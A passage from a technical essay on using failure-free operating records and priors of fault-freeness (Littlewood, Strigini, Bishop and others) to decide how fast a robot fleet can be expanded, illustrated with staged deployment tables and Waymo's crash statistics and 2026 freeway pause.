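Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work out what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after $t$ hours without a failure. Let the hazard rate be an unknown constant $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of $t$ clean hours is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the observer starts out treating every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible, Bayes' theorem gives $\lambda$ the probability density $te^{-\lambda t}$ after the clean record. Averaging the chance of surviving $s$ more hours over that density gives

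$$P(s \text{ more clean hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\,t e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

When $s = t$, a system that has run for $t$ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another $t$ hours without failure.

For the example robot, 128 clean benchmark episodes give an even chance of 128 more, an 18% chance of a clean working day and a 0.06% chance of a clean year. A 99% chance of a clean year requires 99 clean robot-years. (The 298 years in the earlier calculation answer a stricter question, since they give 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1%.)

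Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because developers usually know something about their product. But prior knowledge has to be very strong to change the result. They consider an observer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million. Before the test, one prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the system a 45.8% chance of lasting that long, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

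### A prior chance of near-perfection

A prior probability that the system has no dangerous design faults is especially useful, because a system without such faults will never fail from one, however long it runs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that if engineers can justify a probability $P$ that the system is fault-free, its chance of surviving any period is at least $P$.

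A clean record raises this forecast, but by how much depends on the failure rates that the system might have if it isn't fault-free. Engineers rarely know these, so Strigini and Povyakalo look for the worst case. They prove that it puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate. In continuous time, the forecast is then

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \frac{P+(1-P)e^{-\lambda(t+s)}}{P+(1-P)e^{-\lambda t}}.$$

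A very high failure rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one is unlikely to cause a failure soon. The worst rate lies in between, where a faulty system could easily have survived so far by luck. For $s = t$, the minimum probability of survival is $2\sqrt P/(1+\sqrt P)$, which is 83% for $P = 0.5$ and 97% for $P = 0.9$, compared with 50% for the observer who knows nothing.

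Bishop and colleagues use this to limit the length of the next stage. The table shows, for each prior, how much longer the system can operate if the owner requires a 95% chance of no mishap during that time. The first row uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula, and the last column assumes that every stage runs for its full allowed length without a mishap.

| Prior probability of being fault-free | Next stage, as a multiple of all clean operation so far | Stages needed to increase total exposure a hundredfold |
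|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | 0.05 | 90 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 26 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.92 | 5 | 3 |

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior, which someone has to justify. Bishop and colleagues doubt that a complex machine-learning control system could be fault-free, but think a simple safety monitor might be, at least in a restricted environment. A failure rate that is negligible over the planned stage is almost as good as zero. For the example robot, the best candidate for a fault-free component is a shield with a proven invariant set. $P$ is then roughly the probability that the proof is correct and its model fits the real building.

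A developer could also cite earlier products to support the prior. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method will succeed again after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, if nothing else is known about it. To justify a prior of 0.9, a developer would need eight earlier robots, all similar to this one and all known to be near-perfect, and few developers have such a record.

Even a small doubt about a safety analysis can greatly increase the estimated risk. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gives the example of a 90% belief that the failure probability per mission is $10^{-7}$ and a 10% belief that it is $10^{-2}$. The average is about $10^{-3}$, ten thousand times the figure the safety analysis supports. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders of how wrong a safety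 assessment can be.

### One stage for the example robot

Assume the engineers can justify a 90% probability that the shielded robot is near-perfect, meaning its yearly risk of injuring someone is at most 0.001%. The owner requires a 95% chance that each stage passes without an injury.

The pilot runs ten robots for three months, or 2.5 robot-years. It can't meet the 95% requirement because there is no record yet, so the forecast is only the prior's 90%. Only deployment can provide that record, so the owner has to limit the harm during the pilot by other means. A supervisor with a stop button could accompany each robot, provided that every stop that prevented a collision counts as a failure.

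If the pilot has no failures, the table allows three times as much operation in the next stage, or 7.5 robot-years, which thirty robots can complete in three months. The chance that this stage also has no failures depends heavily on the prior. With no prior knowledge, it is only 25% after 2.5 failure-free robot-years, and the zero-failure bound can't rule out a yearly failure risk of 70%.

If every stage is clean, the fleet can grow quickly:

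| Quarter | Robots | Robot-years in the quarter | Clean robot-years by its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pilot) | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 120 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 480 | 120 | 160 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 | 410 |

The rule would allow 1,920 robots in the fifth quarter, but the owner needs only 1,000. Over that quarter's 250 robot-years, the remaining risk from a near-perfect robot adds about 0.25 percentage points to the chance of an injury.

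The prior limits the total risk over a four-stage programme to about 10% when each stage has a 5% risk. This is lower than the 19% from compounding the four risks because the failure rate that is worst for one stage isn't the worst for the next. An owner who finds a 5% risk per stage too high can ask for 1%, but with the same prior, each stage could then add only about 0.3 times the exposure so far.

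A larger fleet also accumulates robot-years faster, so a growing fleet reaches the limit sooner. Bishop and colleagues describe five vehicles that run for two years without a mishap, under a prior that permits five times the past exposure. At that fleet size, the clean record covers the next ten years. If a factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the record covers only about ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year, the record covers more than 15 months.

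### When to stop

After any injury, the owner should halt the fleet and find the cause. Bishop and colleagues note that a single mishap completely undermines confidence under their method, because it shows that the system isn't fault-free.

Minor incidents call for a rule that tolerates a few. Suppose one scraped shelf per robot-year is acceptable and four are not. After $T$ robot-years and $n$ scrapes, the evidence for the higher rate over the lower one is

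$$\Lambda = n\ln4-3T.$$

The owner lets the fleet grow when $\Lambda$ falls to −2.94, withdraws it when $\Lambda$ reaches 2.94, and otherwise continues the pilot. These thresholds limit the chance of wrongly expanding the fleet, and of wrongly withdrawing it, to about 5% each. This sequential probability ratio test, developed by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, lets the owner check the record every day without inflating the error rates. With no scrapes, the ten pilot robots pass this test after 36 days. Each scrape delays them by 17 days, and a third scrape within the first two weeks ends the pilot. Even if the robots pass, the pilot must still complete its 2.5 robot-years to satisfy the rule for injuries.

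After a failure, developers normally repair the fault and test again. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines how long the new test should be. Repeating the original test can be too lenient if the repair doesn't work. For an observer with no prior knowledge, one failure in a total of $t$ hours lowers the predicted probability of no failure in the next $s$ hours from $t/(t+s)$ to its square. Reaching 95% then requires about $38s$ hours of total exposure instead of $19s$. If the failure came early in the first test, a second test of $19s$ hours leaves the total well below $38s$.

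A repair can also make the software less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini say the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be running the software for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. They also describe diminishing returns from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure increased less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often.

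### Updates and new buildings

All of these forecasts assume that neither the robot nor its surroundings change. Retraining the policy breaks this assumption, so data collected before retraining no longer counts toward the risk estimate, as in simulated tests.

Developers can keep some of the earlier evidence if they have good reason to think that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses $\phi$ for the probability that it is. If $\phi = 1$, the old version's failure-free miles count as evidence about the new one. If $\phi = 0.9$ and the old robot had a 95% chance of completing the next stage without failure, the updated robot is only guaranteed a chance of about 86%, since in the other 10% of cases it could be arbitrarily bad. More failure-free operation by the old version cannot raise this guarantee above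 90%, so the new version has to add a failure-free record of its own, preferably on a small part of the fleet first.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that combines data from operation before a change with prior confidence that the software is fault-free, which helps when there is little data from after the change.

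A new environment has a similar effect. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knows how to measure the difference between two environments well enough to convert a reliability figure for one into a figure for the other. Ten robots in quiet offices therefore provide little evidence about failure risk in a hospital, so the owner should start the hospital deployment with another small stage.

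Repetition within one environment can also mislead, as when a robot drives down the same empty corridor every day and meets few new situations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers tests whose outcomes may depend on one another. More failure-free tests can't reduce confidence that the software's failure rate is below a given bound, provided the software might be perfect. If perfection is ruled out, more failure-free tests can eventually reduce that confidence, because a very long run of them starts to suggest that the tests are all alike.

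### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has one of the largest public records of autonomous machines working among people. Its cars are not agents from a safe reinforcement learning benchmark, so their record can't validate a benchmark score, but it does show what operating experience can establish.

Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer over the same distance. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

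In this comparison, Waymo counts every injury crash that it had to report to the federal road safety regulator, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police crash reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

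The 0.67 figure is based on about 182 injury crashes, enough to estimate an average rate to within roughly 15% at 95% confidence. Estimates for rarer harm are much less certain because the published figures imply only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to assess deaths alone. The analysis also pools many software versions and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo uses other methods to judge whether the cars are safe enough before each software release, and doesn't use this analysis to claim that they are.

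Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports broadly similar results from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's newer analysis found 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict, but the overall average in the earlier data clearly hid the higher rate in Austin.

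### The same flaw in every car

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) describes another incident, in which a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

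Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, its second such halt of the year, although Potter notes that the DMV's order covers only California. Waymo had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Freeway tests with trained specialists continue (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*), so in effect the cars have returned to an earlier stage of deployment.

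None of this contradicts the 82% reduction. The comparison leaves out freeways, and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything isn't counted as an injury crash. But even a flaw that did injure people could barely change the average. If one mile in 100,000 passed through an unusual work zone where the cars had 1,000 injury crashes per million miles, about 1,500 times their normal rate, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68. Over 271 million miles, that would add about three crashes to the expected 182, far fewer than the random variation in the total.

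A shared flaw also makes failures cluster, as in the earlier example of ten robots with one policy. Suppose 200 cars pass a new work zone in one night, each with a 1% chance of misreading it. If the cars have human drivers who err independently, about two will misread it. If they all run the same software, most likely none will, but there is a 1% chance that all 200 will. But identical software also lets the operator withdraw or correct every car at once, as Waymo did with its freeway rides.

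The owner of the example robots should therefore keep a separate record for each unusual situation and count near misses as well as injuries. After four clean quarters, the fleet has 160 robot-years of experience, but this includes only about 160 fire drills if each building holds one a year while its robot is working. By the zero-failure bound, the robots could still fail in up to 1.9% of drills, which for a fleet of 1,000 would mean up to about 19 failures a year during evacuations.
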